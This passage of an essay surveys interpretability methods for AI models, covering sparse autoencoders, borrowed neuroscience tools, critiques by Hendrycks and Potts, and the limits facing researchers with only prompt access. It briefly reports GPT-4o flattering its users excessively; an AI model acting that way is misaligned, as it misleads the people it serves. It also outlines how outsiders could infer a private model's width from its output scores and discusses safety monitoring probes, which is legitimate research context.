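When a model packs three features into a vector with two positions, as in the earlier example, their directions can be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is active, with a strength of 2, the activations are about (−1, 1.73). Principal component analysis can give at most two variables here, and will usually need both to describe this point. An autoencoder with three features can describe it with one number, the 2. Autoencoders therefore suit models that pack their features this way.

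The penalty can also favour the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "red" and "square" along perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. For a red square, two separate features add 2λ to the penalty, but a single combined feature has a strength of √2 and adds only about 1.41λ. If red squares are common in the training data, the autoencoder may learn the combined feature even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

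This helps to explain why an autoencoder's features can change when researchers retrain it. According to Hu and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the subspaces the features occupied were still reproducible. A claim about a group of related features is therefore safer than a claim about one of them. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version can also push the network into states it never normally enters, so experiments on features need the same checks as patching.

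In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. This result is good evidence against using them for monitoring when labelled examples are available. It is less relevant to their main advantage, which is that they can suggest features nobody thought to label.

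Dimensionality reduction can discard information that matters in other settings. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on methods that neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, cites evidence that a simplified description can match a model on familiar data and fail on new data. For example, a direction may account for almost none of the variation in a model's activations on formal documents but become important in casual conversation. A researcher who kept only the largest components from the formal documents would discard it. With full access, the researcher can replace the activations with the simplified version, run the rest of the network on new inputs and see where the answers change.

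### Whether neuroscience methods disappoint in both fields

*Trading places* argues more broadly that prediction can't replace explanation. Neuroscientists have become more interested in prediction and machine learning researchers in explanation, and each field has adopted the other's tools. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but can also cause headaches, so an algorithm might predict the relief from the headaches. But curing the headaches would not bring back the symptoms. A causal explanation identifies the relationships that survive such an intervention.

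The essay then argues that researchers who want explanations of AI models will meet the same problems as neuroscientists. It cites the complexity proofs, experiments that locate a function in the wrong place, and the failures of simplified descriptions, and concludes that they should worry anyone who expects much from neuroscience tools in either field. Calling the complexity barriers "insurmountable" overstates the proofs, because easier questions and networks with helpful structure may still be tractable. The essay also gives little weight to what full access makes possible. AI researchers discovered the false locations by trying random heads and planting hidden pathways, controls that neuroscientists can rarely run.

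Hu and colleagues responded to similar problems by turning their questions about any interesting finding into five principles, and added a "Principle 0" about the effect of measurement choices. Under the five principles, researchers should (1) treat their choice of what to study as a hypothesis, (2) distinguish information a network contains from information it uses, (3) distinguish a component's importance from its role, (4) distinguish its role from the way the components work together, and (5) look for what stays the same under different conditions.

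In the GPT-2 Small example, the layer contained information about the order of the names, but mostly in dimensions that later components ignore (Principle 2). Patching the misleading direction changed the answer but did not reveal the direction's normal role (Principle 3). For Principle 5, Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a model's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. A researcher who described only the components would have had to redo the description for each model.

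The principles pass the full-access test because none of them depends on a shortage of data. They help researchers avoid unjustified conclusions, but they don't reduce the number of combinations to test or set a standard for how much evidence is enough. Hu and colleagues don't test whether people who follow the principles make better predictions.

### Explanations short enough to use

Even a complete and correct account of a model may be too long for anyone to understand. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, bases much of the case against mechanistic interpretability on this point in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If that were possible, Hendrycks argues, developers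 could probably make the model far smaller. A summary also tends to leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie.

Hendrycks adds that the field's record is poor. In a 2023 example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. The components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study without following every molecule, and recommends starting from patterns of activity across many units. Researchers have used such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack.

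The argument about length is strong against explaining a whole model at once, but weaker against explaining one behaviour. For example, a few sentences were enough to explain why a small model would close long nested lists wrongly, and the model did make the predicted error. Hendrycks's alternative also relies on interventions, so anyone who uses it to explain a model, rather than only to control it, also has to rule out misleading patches.

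Potts (2025), who co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues, answers several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts points out that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty. This is a good reason to attempt interpretability, but not strong evidence that it will succeed. The computer chip was also a deterministic system that people had built, and the complexity proofs apply to deterministic networks.

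Potts gives examples of analysis that led to better models but concedes that interpretability had no clear success in safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's post-training and system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix it. Google DeepMind has since added probes to Gemini that use internal activations to detect harmful requests. These are a partial counterexample, since they serve safety but don't explain how the model works.

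Potts thinks someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely mainly on large-scale attempts to make the model misbehave. Potts would still invest in interpretability for the long term, expecting these tests to become less reliable as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them.

### Researchers with partial access

Outsiders can often do only behavioural testing on a company's private model. If they can only send prompts and read the answers, they can't record from a single unit, as a neuroscientist can with an electrode. In other respects they have more access than the neuroscientist, since they can start each conversation afresh and present thousands of prompts.

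The case for dropping a method assumes that researchers have the access it was designed to do without, so some of the verdicts change here. Averaging repeated trials becomes useful again, because the service picks tokens at random and usually hides most of their probabilities. If a model refuses a request in 30 of 100 independent attempts, the standard error of its refusal rate is

√(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.046

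or 4.6 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts it falls to about 1.4. A developer who wants the probability of the next token can read it from a single run.

Outsiders can also plot a tuning curve for the whole model, for example by making a request gradually more suspicious and recording how often the model refuses. They can remove parts of the prompt, though not parts of the network. The number of combinations is again a problem, since a 20-word prompt has over a million subsets of words. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest part of an input that determines the output is computationally hard even for a network with one hidden layer.

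Dimensionality reduction can even reveal the width of a private model. A language model scores all possible next tokens by multiplying one vector by a matrix, and its width is the number of entries in that vector. For GPT-2 Small, the vector has 768 entries and there are about 50,000 scores. If a service returned every score before the model converted them into probabilities, an outsider could collect the scores for 1,000 prompts and find that they vary in only 768 dimensions. Services that return only text or a few probabilities make this much harder.

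Spike sorting and inferring connections from correlated activity remain useless to these outsiders, because both need some internal recording to work on.

Many outsiders study models with public weights instead. Liu and Chen, who work for a certification authority and an oil and gas company in China, had full access to all four models they studied. The largest had about 7 billion weights, while the model in the cyber-misuse study had 501 billion. Using a smaller public model to learn about a private one is like using mice to learn about people. The findings may carry over, but researchers have to test whether they do, and outsiders can test only predictions about the private model's behaviour.

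Developers have the weights but not unlimited computing power, so they still need samples of inputs, quick estimates of which components matter, and probes that can run during every conversation.
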